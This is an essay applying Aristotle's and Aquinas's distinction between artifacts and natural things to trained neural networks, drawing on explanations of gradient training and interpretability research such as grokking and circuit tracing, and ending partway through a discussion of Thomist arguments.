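# Whether trained neural networks are artifacts in the Aristotelian sense

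## What Aristotle and Aquinas mean by an artifact

For Aristotle, an artifact is something that human art produces, such as a bed, a coat or a house, while olive trees, dogs and stones exist by nature. Wood has no tendency of its own to become a bed. A carpenter arranges it into one for a purpose. Thomas Aquinas adopted the distinction in the thirteenth century and passed it on, with some changes, to the Catholic philosophical tradition, which still uses it.

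A trained neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers set up a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a measured error, but they don't choose each weight or write down the organization that results. Since 2025 developers, critics and a papal encyclical have described such systems as "grown" or "cultivated" more than built. Whether that is more than a figure of speech depends on what an artifact is. Some philosophers hold that a trained network is an artifact like any other, and others deny it. Still others hold that computation exists only for an observer who interprets a machine in a certain way, which would leave only the hardware to classify.

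### Nature as an inner source of change

Aristotle explains artifacts in the *Physics* by defining nature and contrasting artifacts with natural things. Some things, he writes, exist by nature, and others from other causes. Animals and their parts, plants, and the simple bodies (earth, fire, air and water) exist by nature, and each has within itself a source of change and rest. Change here includes movement from place to place, growth and shrinkage, and alteration in quality, so a falling stone and a ripening olive both count. The definition includes rest because a thing's nature also accounts for where its change stops. The stone settles on the ground, and the olive tree stops growing at about the height of an olive tree. A bed or a coat, considered as a product of art, has no inborn impulse to change.

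An artifact has a source of change inside it, but that source belongs to its material. A bed falls when it slides off a cart, and rots when left in the rain, because it is wood, not because it is a bed. If it were sawn into planks, the planks would fall in the same way, and a table made from them would rot too. Aristotle therefore says that an artifact has no inner source of change "in so far as" it is an artifact, a qualification translators also render as "qua" or "as such".

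Aristotle defines a nature as a cause of a thing's moving or staying at rest that belongs to the thing directly, because of what the thing is, and not by coincidence. The last condition excludes sources of change that merely happen to be inside the thing, as when a doctor cures himself. Papandreou (2023), in *Aristotle's Building Blocks in the Physics*, a chapter of her book on Aristotle's view of artifacts, borrows an illustration from another scholar. If having a source of change inside it were enough to make a thing natural, the Trojan horse would be a natural being.

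Aristotle also reports a thought experiment from Antiphon, a sophist of the fifth century BC. If someone buried a bed and the rotting wood gained the power to send up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, not a bed. Antiphon concluded that the real nature of the bed is the wood, and that the carpenter's arrangement is only an incidental attribute of it. By the same reasoning, if wood is related to earth as the bed is related to wood, then the nature of wood is earth. Some early thinkers concluded that one or more of the elements are all that exists, and that everything else is a passing state of them.

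Aristotle accepts the observation but uses it to argue against the conclusion. Human beings come from human beings, though beds do not come from beds. If the bed's shape is shown to be a matter of art because it does not come up again, then by the same reasoning the human form, which comes up again in each generation, is a matter of nature. He adds that a thing is more properly what it is when it has its form than when it is only capable of having it. A stack of timber is not yet a bed, and whatever is going to become flesh is not yet flesh. Form is therefore more properly called nature than matter is.

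By the test of the planted bed, an arrangement is natural if it renews itself out of the thing's own resources. An arrangement that fails this test may still be natural, since Aristotle lists earth among natural things even though a clod of earth has no offspring.

### The four causes of a bed

Aristotle says that we do not think we know a thing until we have grasped the "why" of it, and he distinguishes four kinds of answer to a "why" question. Scholars call them the four causes, although "explanations" would often be a better word. For a bed, the matter is the wood, which existed before the bed and persists in it. The form is the organization that makes the wood a bed and not a table. The carpenter, who began the change, is what later writers call the efficient cause. The end, or final cause, of the bed is sleeping.

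A cause can be stated more or less exactly. A man builds because he is a builder, and a builder builds because he has the art of building, so the art is the most exact source of the change. Art (*techne* in Greek, *ars* in Latin) means a reasoned skill in making that works from a knowledge of causes. A carpenter may also be pale or musical, but that is a coincidence and doesn't explain the bed he makes.

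Matter is a relative notion. Wood is matter for a bed, but it also has its own form, which makes it wood and not earth. Each form requires a suitable kind of matter. The doctrine that bodily things consist of matter and form is called hylomorphism, from the Greek *hyle*, "matter", which ordinarily meant timber, and *morphe*, "form".

An olive tree's form, source of change and end are closely related. The tree came from another olive tree, which has the same kind of form, and its end is the grown tree, which is that form complete. In a bed, the three are separate. The form is in the wood, the source of the change is in the carpenter, and the end is the sleeper's use of the bed. Aristotle adds that makers prepare their material with a view to the product's function, whereas in natural things the matter is there all along.

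### Substantial forms, accidental forms and ends

Aquinas sharpened the notion of form in *De principiis naturae* ("On the Principles of Nature"), a short early treatise, by distinguishing substantial forms from accidental ones. A substantial form makes something exist as one thing of its kind, with its own nature and powers. The standard example is the soul of an animal. An accidental form gives a further character to something that already exists, as paleness does to a human being. Aquinas argues that the shape of a copper statue is accidental because the copper existed as copper before it had that shape and does not need the shape in order to exist. He extends this to all the forms that art introduces, because art works only on things that nature has already brought into existence.

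The bed fits this description. Its planks were wood before the carpenter touched them, and they remain wood while the bed stands and after someone takes it apart, so no substance has appeared or vanished. When an olive tree dies, however, a substance does vanish. The trunk looks the same for a while, but it no longer feeds, grows or heals, because the form that made it one living thing is gone.

Aquinas concludes in his *Commentary on the Physics* that no artifact has in itself the principle of its own making. The source of the making is distinct from the artifact, even when the two happen to be in the same place. In ancient physics, by contrast, fire rises because it is light, and the body that rises is always the one that is light.

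Ends can similarly be divided into intrinsic and imposed. An intrinsic end belongs to a thing by its nature, as when an olive tree grows towards maturity and fruit whether or not anyone wants olives. An imposed end comes from a maker or a user, as with a bed, because nothing in the wood itself is directed towards sleep.

An end imposed by a maker can still be the artifact's own. Later in the *Physics*, Aristotle argues that natural things have ends because the products of art have them and art imitates nature. Papandreou points out that this inference requires the products of art to have ends in the full sense, and she concludes that for Aristotle artifacts have intrinsic ends, namely their proper functions. Ordinary speech gives her some support, since we call a bed that collapses under a sleeper a bad bed, not just a disappointment to its owner. Whether a thing has an end is a separate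 question from where the end came from, so the bed really has its function even though it has it because a carpenter made it for that purpose.

An artifact's users may have less say than its maker in what it is for. Aristotle mentions the strigil, a scraper that ancient bathers used to clean their skin. Someone might draw off liquid with it, but Papandreou (2023), in *Artefacts as Hylomorphic Compounds*, takes Aristotle to hold that this would not change what a strigil is for, however many people did it. The contemporary philosopher Hilary Kornblith has suggested instead that later users' intentions can override the maker's.

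### How a thing came to be, and what governs it afterwards

Aquinas's remark about the principle of a thing's own making, like the sentence of Aristotle's he is commenting on, concerns how artifacts originate, while the definition of nature concerns how a thing behaves once it exists. The two are easy to confuse because both classify beds as artifacts and wild olive trees as natural. Papandreou separates them, and on her reading whether something is an artifact or a natural being depends much more on whether it has an inner source of its behaviour than on its history.

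A domestic olive tree exists only because a grower planted it where it would not have sprouted unaided, but its sprouting is still a natural event, and it goes on to live the life of an olive tree. Similarly, people can freeze water on purpose, and the ice behaves exactly like ice from a pond. The extreme case is theriac, an old drug with dozens of hard-to-find ingredients, which nobody would expect to arise without a skilled maker. Aristotle holds that a true mixture is uniform throughout, so that every part has the character of the whole, and such a mixture has its own characteristic ways of acting and of reacting to other things. Papandreou infers that theriac is a natural being, although only art can produce it. This is her least secure case, because Aristotle's list of natural things names the elements and things like them but doesn't mention drugs, and she herself calls mixtures tricky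 to assess.

Something can also lack an inner source of behaviour without being made by art. A swallow builds its nest without art or deliberation, so the nest has a natural cause, but unlike the swallow it has no inner source of behaviour. Chance can also produce such a thing. For Aristotle, chance is the coincidental cause of a result that someone could have aimed at. Suppose a stone breaks loose, strikes other stones on the way down, and lands smooth and flat enough to sit on. Papandreou counts it as a seat, even though a mason usually makes one. (The stone example comes from later commentators. Aristotle's own is a tripod that falls and lands on its feet.) A house could not arise this way, because stones move downwards by themselves but do not move themselves into walls and a roof.

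Aristotle's distinction between artifacts and natural things has a philosophical reason to separate a thing's origin from its behaviour. In Plato's *Timaeus* a divine craftsman makes the whole cosmos, and if everything a craftsman makes is an artifact, then dogs and olive trees are artifacts too and nothing in the cosmos is natural. On Papandreou's reading, Aristotle can accept that living things have such a maker and still call them natural, because they have their own source of change. Aquinas needs the same answer because he believed that God created everything else that exists.

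If she is right, whether a network is an artifact depends partly on what governs it once it is finished. Saying that engineers grow or build it does not settle the question, because both verbs describe only its origin.

### Is a bed a thing in its own right?

If the form of a bed is accidental, a bed may be nothing more than wood in a certain arrangement. Scholars of Aristotle discuss this as a question about substance. In his *Categories*, a substance is an individual thing that has properties without being a property of anything else, and that remains the same thing while its properties change. A bed meets this definition as well as a dog does. In the *Metaphysics* the standard is stricter, and the lists of recognized substances include animals, plants, their parts, the elements and the heavens, but no artifacts.

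Modern interpreters disagree about how to read this, and Papandreou (2023), in *Introduction*, groups them by whether they think substance comes in degrees. Those who think it doesn't can cite a passage where Aristotle suggests that perhaps only things put together by nature are substances. Those who think it does cite places where he calls human beings and plants substances "most of all". Interpreters also disagree about what artifacts lack. Lewis says they lack an inner source of motion and rest. Shields says they lack a principle of self-direction, and compares them to mere heaps. Gill and Irwin, who allow artifacts some degree of substance, say they lack a soul, while Furth and Koslicki point to the loose tie between their matter and form. Katayama, who wrote the only earlier book on the subject, makes eternity a criterion for substance. Animals share in eternity by reproducing, which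 has the odd result that animals that cannot reproduce are not substances, just as beds are not.

Papandreou argues that artifacts come into existence as new items, and so are not heaps or matter with an extra property. When Socrates learns music, he persists through the change and acquires a skill. But when a sculptor carves a Hermes out of a block, Aristotle says that a statue has come to be without qualification, not that the block has acquired a trait. He lists the statue with the plants and animals that come from seed. Such things arise by change of shape, addition, subtraction, putting parts together or alteration of the material. In every case, Papandreou observes, the matter itself changes towards a definite form.

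This condition keeps us from counting a new object whenever someone puts an old one to a new use. A rock used as a paperweight is still just a rock, and a cucumber eaten in the morning does not become a new object called a breakfast. But someone who smooths the rock to make it a better paperweight has made an artifact.

She finds further support in what Aristotle says about unity and language. He counts a casket as one thing in its own right because glue or nails make its parts continuous, whereas a man and his musical skill are one only coincidentally. He also remarks that people call a bed wooden rather than wood, as if they recognized that the product is something other than its material. This remark is decent evidence of what Aristotle thought, though the way people speak is weak evidence about what exists. Finally, she argues that the form in the carpenter's mind is of the same kind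 as the form in the bed, much as a parent tree has the same kind of form as its offspring.

She still does not count the bed as a substance, and she explains why in *Conclusions*, the last chapter of the same book. Aristotle holds that no substance has parts that exist in it as actual things, but artifacts do have such parts. The handle, wall and bottom of a porcelain mug are ultimately just porcelain, and what they are does not depend on the mug. A dog's leg, by contrast, is what it is only as part of the dog. On this account, artifacts are real and new, and they have some unity, but less than living things do.

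Her terms conflict with those of Aquinas, because she says the bed has a substantial form and he says that every artificial form is accidental. I don't expect the texts to settle this.

Aristotle left no treatise on artifacts and had no single word for them. Although the two accounts conflict, they agree that an artifact's materials keep their own being inside the product and have no tendency of their own towards its form. One can check this in a given case.

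### Four marks of an artifact

The wooden bed has four features that one can look for separately in anything else.

An artifact's source of change lies outside it. The test is whether behaviour peculiar to the thing comes from the thing as such, from its materials, or from someone else. By this test, a swallow's nest has an external source of change although no art produced it, while a domestic olive does not, even if a grower planted it. Machines are harder to place. Aristotle knew of automata that kept moving by themselves, and Papandreou still classes them as artifacts because whoever built the mechanism gave them the ability to move. That reason depends on their origin, which her own distinction had set aside.

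An artifact's form is accidental. Its materials were already things of some kind before the maker arranged them, they remain those things in the product, and they would still exist if it were taken apart. Theriac does not meet this description if it is a true mixture, because its ingredients have altered one another and become a single stuff.

An artifact's end is imposed by its maker or users. A bed's purpose, for example, depends on what somebody wanted it for. We can test other things by asking whether they would still be for something if no maker or user had ever had a purpose for them. An olive tree would. A stone that fell into the shape of a seat had no maker, so any purpose it serves comes from the people who sit on it.

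An artifact's form was present in a maker's mind before the artifact was made. Aquinas calls such a pattern an exemplar. Sawdust does not meet this condition, because the carpenter produces it without trying to, so Papandreou does not count it as an artifact proper. The condition requires knowledge as well as an intention, because art in Aristotle's sense includes knowing what the product is, how to make it and why the procedure works. The person who assembles the product need not have this knowledge. Someone who puts together an IKEA bookcase may understand very little of it, but the designer's knowledge reaches the bookcase through the instructions. Long experience can also take the place of art. If someone knows how to build a sound house and does so, but cannot explain why the method works, Papandreou still counts the result as a house and an artifact, though not a typical one.

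## What engineers write and what training produces

Whether a trained network had an exemplar depends on how much of it the engineers had in mind. The code they write for it does not change during training, so a trained network differs from an untrained one of the same design almost entirely in its weights.

### How engineers make a network

A neural network is a long calculation. It multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to each total, such as replacing negative totals with zero. It then repeats these steps on the results, usually many times. Engineers call each round a layer and call the units that hold the totals neurons.

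The engineers begin with the architecture, meaning the number and size of the layers and the connections between them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a small language model with a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, the words and fragments of words that the model reads and writes. The model has 16 layers and represents each token internally as 2,048 numbers. Each layer has 16 attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. These choices give the model 1.48 billion weights but do not determine their values. The program initially sets the weights at random, and a language model in that state produces gibberish.

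The engineers then choose the training data and a formula for measuring error. In the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The error is large if the model gives a low probability to the token that follows. Nobody has to supply the right answers, because the text already contains them.

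Training consists of a very large number of small corrections. To illustrate one, suppose a network has a single weight of 0.5, and its output is the weight multiplied by the input. The input is 2 and the target is 3.

- The output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4.
- The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. Here it is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that raising the weight will lower the error.
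- The program multiplies the gradient by a step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight: 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3.
- The output is now 1.3 × 2 = 2.6, and the error is (2.6 − 3)² = 0.16.

A second step moves the weight to 1.46 and reduces the error to 0.0064. Further steps bring the weight closer to 1.5, which would give exactly 3. People choose the step size, and a bad choice can make the procedure fail. With a step size of 0.3, the first step would move the weight past 1.5 to 2.9, and the error would rise to 7.84.

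To train a language model, a program calculates a gradient for every weight, averaged over many examples, and adjusts all the weights at once. The effect of changing one weight depends on the values of the others, and nobody knows how to find the final values except by running the procedure. Engineers stop it after a set amount of data, or when the error on examples they have held back stops falling.

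A pretrained language model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, describes the usual sequence. After pretraining and two shorter stages of a similar kind, the developers used supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. They then used preference tuning, which relies on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, in which the model's own answers receive rewards. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes how this last stage works. One process generates answers, and another uses them to adjust the weights so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. The developers also discarded questions that the model already answered correctly too often, because it would have learned little from them.

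In reinforcement learning, people decide what counts as success, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem, without having to write the solution. The weights still change by gradient steps. Developers can also vary the sequence of training stages, and *Represented but misread* (2026) lists a version of Olmo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

| | What people specify | What people do not specify |
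|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The number, size and connections of the layers | What a particular neuron or layer will do |
| Weights | The rule for drawing random starting values | The final value of any weight |
| Data | Which texts or examples to include, and how much of each | Which regularities in them the network will rely on |
| Error measure | The formula | The method by which the network reaches a low error |
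| Adjustment | The step size, any penalty on large weights, and when to stop | The order in which abilities appear |
| Further training | Example answers, preferences between answers, and rules for rewards | How the network produces the rewarded behaviour, and what it does in unfamiliar cases |

Engineers still influence the parts of a network that they do not specify. They choose the data and the penalty with particular results in mind, and changing either can produce a different network. But they usually learn what is inside the network by examining it after training, as they would with something they had not made.

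### A small network whose algorithm researchers recovered

Training can leave more inside a network than a table of memorized answers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, showed this in detail for at least one network. They trained a single-layer network to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 20, the sum is 120 and the answer is 7. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 possible pairs. The input presented each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that, for example, 5 is between 4 and 6.

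The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on pairs it had not been trained on. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump "grokking". Memorization cannot explain it, because the network had no stored answers for pairs outside the training data.

Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and found that the network added by rotation. Imagine a dial with 113 marks. Turning it by 100 marks and then by another 20 takes the pointer past the starting point and leaves it at 7. The network represents a number *a* by the sine and cosine of an angle, *wa*, where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113. It then combines the two inputs by an identity familiar from school trigonometry:

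cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A similar identity gives the sine. To score each possible answer *c*, the network calculates cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct remainder. One dial would separate the candidates poorly, because the next-best answer would score about 0.998. The network therefore uses five dials with different values of *w* and adds their scores, which all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the underlying idea is to treat numbers as rotations and perform one after the other, using sines and cosines to do the calculation.

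The better evidence comes from experiments in which Nanda and colleagues altered the network, because a determined researcher might find waves in almost any large set of numbers. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the error sharply, while removing other frequencies did no harm. When they kept only the part of the neurons' activity that the rotation method uses, the error fell by half. When they removed only that part, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

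The researchers describe the algorithm as fully reverse engineered, which is fair for the method but not for every component. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely matched a simple formula using one of the five frequencies, and the other 79 matched less closely. When the researchers replaced the activity of the 433 with the formula's values, accuracy did not change. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, calls the result "a completely understandable algorithm".

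The researchers also followed the algorithm as it formed. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorized answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 the rotation method took shape, although accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. Accuracy jumped only after that, as the memorized answers faded. The researchers had included weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights, which favored rotation because it needs smaller weights than memorization does. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their networks' accuracy on new pairs never jumped. So a human choice helped decide which method prevailed, but the researchers had not written the rotation method into the code and had to work it out from the weights.

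The algorithm a network learns can also depend on its architecture. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can solve the same problem with a different algorithm. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method again in a network that generates images.

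### Tracing the steps of a language model

Analyzing the addition network took a great deal of manual work, even though the network did only one narrow task. A commercial language model does many tasks, and its neurons are harder to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which their employer, Anthropic, had released in October 2024. They trained a second, more readable system to imitate the model's neurons. This system has 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, explains how to trace the influence of one feature on another for a given prompt.

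The resulting diagram describes the imitation, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the original model. For example, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not explain that result, although the diagram also showed a direct link.

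Claude's method of addition differs from the small network's. To add 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they yield 95. The same 6-and-9 feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps to predict the year of publication, 1995, from the volume number and the journal's founding date. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with a feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

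When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers think the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, while its way of adding developed separately. We therefore cannot find out how such a model works just by asking it.

They also found that features for a possible rhyme, such as "rabbit", were active before the model began the line that would end with it. When they inserted one of two rhyme words into the model's activity in 25 poems, the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. But they found such planning features in only about half of the poems they investigated. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model had no plan or their method had missed it.

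Most of the model remains unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful ones captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The imitation never reproduces the model exactly, so each diagram includes error terms that nobody can interpret. It also takes the attention heads' behaviour as given, so it does not explain why information moves where it does. Anthropic adds that a prompt of a few dozen words can take a person hours to analyse. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the company's summary of the research, says that such models "aren't programmed directly by humans" and arrive "inscrutable to us".

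### A shared set of concepts inside newer models

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic later looked for a structure that many different tasks might share, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, uses derivatives, as gradient training does, but it measures how the output would change if the network's internal activity, rather than its weights, changed slightly. The researchers averaged these derivatives over a thousand prompts. The lens then turns the network's activity at a given layer into a list of words that this activity tends to make the model produce, immediately or later.

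Some of the words on the list never appear in the prompt or the answer. When the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, and the model answered 8. Swapping the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6. In another test, the researchers swapped France for China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap changed all three answers to fit China, which suggests that different parts of the network use the same representation. The method often fails, however. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer 76 times, and 101 times when its strength was doubled.

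Gurnee and colleagues call the activity that the lens can describe the J-space, and they found that the model needs it for only some tasks. When they suppressed its strongest contents, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it failed at nearly all questions that required an unstated intermediate step. They also swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

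The researchers compare this arrangement to the "global workspace", a theory on which the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts a deliberate plan to go shopping, which a person can describe, with the control of posture, which goes unnoticed. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and they point out that it lacks the recurrent loops through which the brain is thought to sustain a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison from the perspective of neuroscience in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of Anthropic's researchers while the study was still changing, partly in response to those questions, so their commentary is informed but not an independent replication.

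The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the network's activity, but its influence can be much greater. The researchers split the model's representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space, which typically held only 6–7% of the variation, and the remainder. When they swapped the J-space part of one concept for that of another, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

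Still, the lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it does not show how those concepts are related. The researchers cannot make sense of some of its readings, and most readings from roughly the first third of the layers are noise. The researchers also have not identified the mechanism that brings a concept into the J-space.

The architecture has no component designated for these shared concepts. The J-space was also present in a model that had only been pretrained, so training on instructions and rewards cannot be its only source. Gurnee and colleagues do not know when in pretraining it appears, or whether it appears gradually or all at once.

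## The case that a trained network is an ordinary artifact

Thomist philosophers who write about AI usually class it with beds and watches, and they do not think training makes a difference. Engineers may not know what is inside a finished network, but they still brought about an arrangement in materials that would never have taken it on by themselves, and they did so for their own purposes.

A shorter argument is that people made the network, so it is an artifact. Hanby, in *Things Beyond Our Control*, calls even the garden in Genesis an artifact. Onyeukaziri (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Notions of the "Natural" and the "Artificial"*, reports that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, classed farms as artificial because people produce them. A trained network is an artifact in this broad sense, but so is a field of corn, and a thing could be both grown and artificial.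 The Thomist claim conflicts with the view that networks are grown only if "artifact" has a narrower sense.

### Why a hammock is an artifact and corn is not

In *Nature versus art*, the American philosopher Edward Feser (2011) supplies the narrower sense by comparing a liana, a jungle vine, with a hammock that Tarzan ties from living lianas. The parts of a liana tend by themselves to work together, taking in water and growing in a certain pattern. The lianas in the hammock have no such tendency to work as a hammock. Tarzan has to arrange them, and unless he prunes and reties them they will grow out of the arrangement. A hammock of dead vines keeps its shape better, but Feser denies that this makes it more natural, because the vines' durability suits them to many uses and is not a tendency to be a hammock. He groups computers with the hammock, along with watches, cars and telephones.

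Feser (2011), in *Reply to Torley and Cudworth*, argues that being made by humans is not enough to make something an artifact. He denies that corn is an artifact, even though it does not grow wild and people bred it from a grass called teosinte, because the breeders only drew out tendencies that the grass already had. He says the same of dog breeds, and adds that water made in a laboratory and human infants are "man-made" in a sense without being artifacts. For him, an artifact must come about through human action, and its parts must have no inner tendency to function together as a whole. Feser (2014), in *Welcome to the machine*, calls human involvement "a secondary issue" and describes a machine as a paradigm of something with a merely accidental form.

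If vines fell by chance into the shape of a hammock, Feser would not call the result an artifact, since nobody made it. He would not call it a natural object either, any more than he would a heap of stones at the foot of a hill.

### The argument in steps

Feser (2023) gives three reasons why artifacts are not true substances: their forms are accidental, their ends come from outside, and their patterns of change and stability are not entirely their own. The following argument applies his account and those of other Thomists to a trained network, although none of them numbers the steps.

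1. People choose what the network is for, the hardware, the data and the training procedure.
2. The optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights, acts as these people's tool, so what it produces is their product.
3. Silicon and the other materials have no tendency of their own towards answering questions.
4. A form that materials take on without any tendency towards it is an accidental form. The organization of a trained network is therefore accidental.
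5. The network's purpose comes from its makers or users, because nothing in the materials is directed towards that purpose. Its end is therefore imposed.
6. A product of human art with an accidental form and an imposed end is an artifact. A trained network is therefore an artifact.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but it proves little by itself, because corn breeders also chose an end, a stock of plants and a procedure. The second premise connects the network with human art. Without it, the network might be a chance arrangement, like the fallen vines. The third premise matters most to the argument, because it distinguishes the network from corn.

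### The optimizer as a tool

According to Aquinas, an axe cuts by its own action, because it is sharp, but it makes a couch only when a craftsman uses it and directs it by his art. By analogy, the optimizer's own action is to change numbers so that a measured error falls. It will do this for any error measure and any data, including ones that yield a useless network. It helps produce a network that answers questions only because engineers chose the measure and the data for that purpose.

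Nobody guides each adjustment of a network's weights the way a craftsman guides each stroke of an axe, but that difference by itself does not count for much against calling the network an artifact. Flour that a watermill grinds while the miller is asleep is still the miller's product.

A miller knows what flour is, and a craftsman directs the axe by the form of the couch he has in mind, but engineers direct the optimizer by a description of the behaviour they want, such as accurate prediction. Nanda and colleagues wanted correct remainders, and they found out only afterwards that their network had obtained them by rotation. If a tool must carry a form from the maker's mind into the material, the optimizer is a tool in a weaker sense than the axe. A Thomist can answer that the engineers did have a form in mind, something like "a thing that adds correctly", and left the details to the process,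 as craftsmen have always done.

### Bells and glazes

A cast bell is plainly an artifact, even though its founder does not fix the exact result beforehand. The mould fixes the shape closely, but the founder cannot be sure of the exact note until the bell has cooled and someone strikes it. Founders therefore often cast a bell slightly too thick and shave metal from the inside, testing the note as they go, until it is right. Training a network also uses a measured error to guide corrections, and nobody fixes the exact result beforehand.

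A potter chooses the minerals in the glaze, the thickness of the coat, the heat of the kiln and the rate of cooling. The coat melts and runs, and as it cools it may crack or form crystals. A skilled potter can encourage crystals but cannot decide where each one will appear, and throws away the pots that come out badly. The glazed pot is still an artifact. Training a network is likewise still human art, which is a good reply to anyone who argues only that nobody chose each weight.

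The reply is weaker against someone who asks what the makers left undecided. The potter lets the kiln determine where the crystals form, which has little to do with the bowl's function, since it holds soup either way. Engineers let training determine how the network does its job. The bell is a closer parallel, because it is made to sound its note. But the founder knows where shaving the bell will lower its note. In training, a program calculates which weights to change, and the engineers only later learn what the changes accomplished, if at all.

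Nature also contributes more in a kiln than in a computer. Crystals form in a glaze because of what its minerals are. Feser thinks that glass, although people make it, plausibly has a substantial form, since he takes it to have causal powers that do not reduce to those of its ingredients. A glaze is a kind of glass, so on his account it would be a natural substance on the surface of an artifact, and its unplanned pattern would come from nature. By contrast, training changes only the electrical states of a chip's memory, and the silicon remains the same stuff.

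This helps the Thomist against the "grown" view, because natural processes contribute less to training a network in a data centre than to firing clay in a kiln. But the Thomist must still explain where the network's unplanned organization came from. The obvious candidates are the data, much of which people wrote, and the optimizer, which people also wrote. The Thomist can therefore trace the organization to human products, but can't say that anyone had that organization in mind.

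### Silicon, and a loaf of bread

Artifacts can serve as material for further artifacts. McInerny, in *A First Glance at St. Thomas Aquinas*, gives the example of a felled oak. Its wood is natural, the logs are already artificial, the lumber is more so, and the house is further still from nature. Yet each depends on natural material: "No nature, no art." A network is many such steps from nature. People refine silicon, make chips from it, and store numbers in the chips.

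Feser makes a similar point about a watch. Its metal parts conduct electricity and bend because they are metal, but they have no tendency to work as the gears of a timepiece. Silicon conducts electricity under some conditions and not others, and chip designers use this property. But it has no more tendency to answer questions than to calculate a payroll, which the same chips will do with a different program. An engineer can erase the weights without harming the chip. Church Life Journal's *What Will a Future with Androids Among Us Look Like?* explains that the program only simulates idealized neurons mathematically, so the word "neural" doesn't refer to anything in the materials.

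Clemens Cavallin, a professor of religion and ethics in Bergen, Norway, is more willing to allow exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence and Christian Culture*, his November 2023 essay in The European Conservative, defines an artifact as the product of art. Cavallin uses "art" to mean culture as a whole, from the mechanical to the fine arts. AI is then a cultural product that makes other cultural products, such as texts and images. This leads him to worry about teachers, who have always inferred what students think from what they write and can no longer safely do so.

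Cavallin's account of artifacts draws on the philosopher Michael Rota, who noticed that Aquinas ascribes a substantial form to bread. Bakers guide the process, but natural principles produce the bread. A house, by contrast, would be a substance only if its wood, stone and metal lost their own forms, as hydrogen and oxygen do when they become water. Cavallin concludes that people could make an AI system that was a substance if its structure came from the natural processes of its parts, with the help of something like heat. He suggests organic or quantum computers as possible cases but does not explain why a quantum computer would qualify. Its parts seem to keep their own forms, as the parts of a house do.

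Feser lists computers among artifacts without making this exception, but he and Cavallin agree that people can make natural substances, such as water. They disagree more about what machines could do. Cavallin thinks an advanced artifact could feasibly have the level of cognition that a sheep shows when it runs from a wolf, even if it had no real concepts. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, holds that AI algorithms "of whatever kind" only simulate intelligence. Present networks are artifacts by the bread test as well as the hammock test, since training does not turn chips into a new kind of stuff as baking turns dough into bread.

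### Where the network's ends come from

Mariusz Tabaczek gives the fullest defence of the fifth premise in *Virtuous AI?* (2024), which asks whether an AI system could acquire virtues. He bases his answer on what AI systems are, because arguments from what current systems fail to do soon lose their force as the field develops. In his view, AI systems are artifacts and "sophisticated aggregates of parts", with only an accidental unity, and their goals come from outside. He calls their goal-directedness "teleonomy", a term the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr favoured for behaviour directed by a program.

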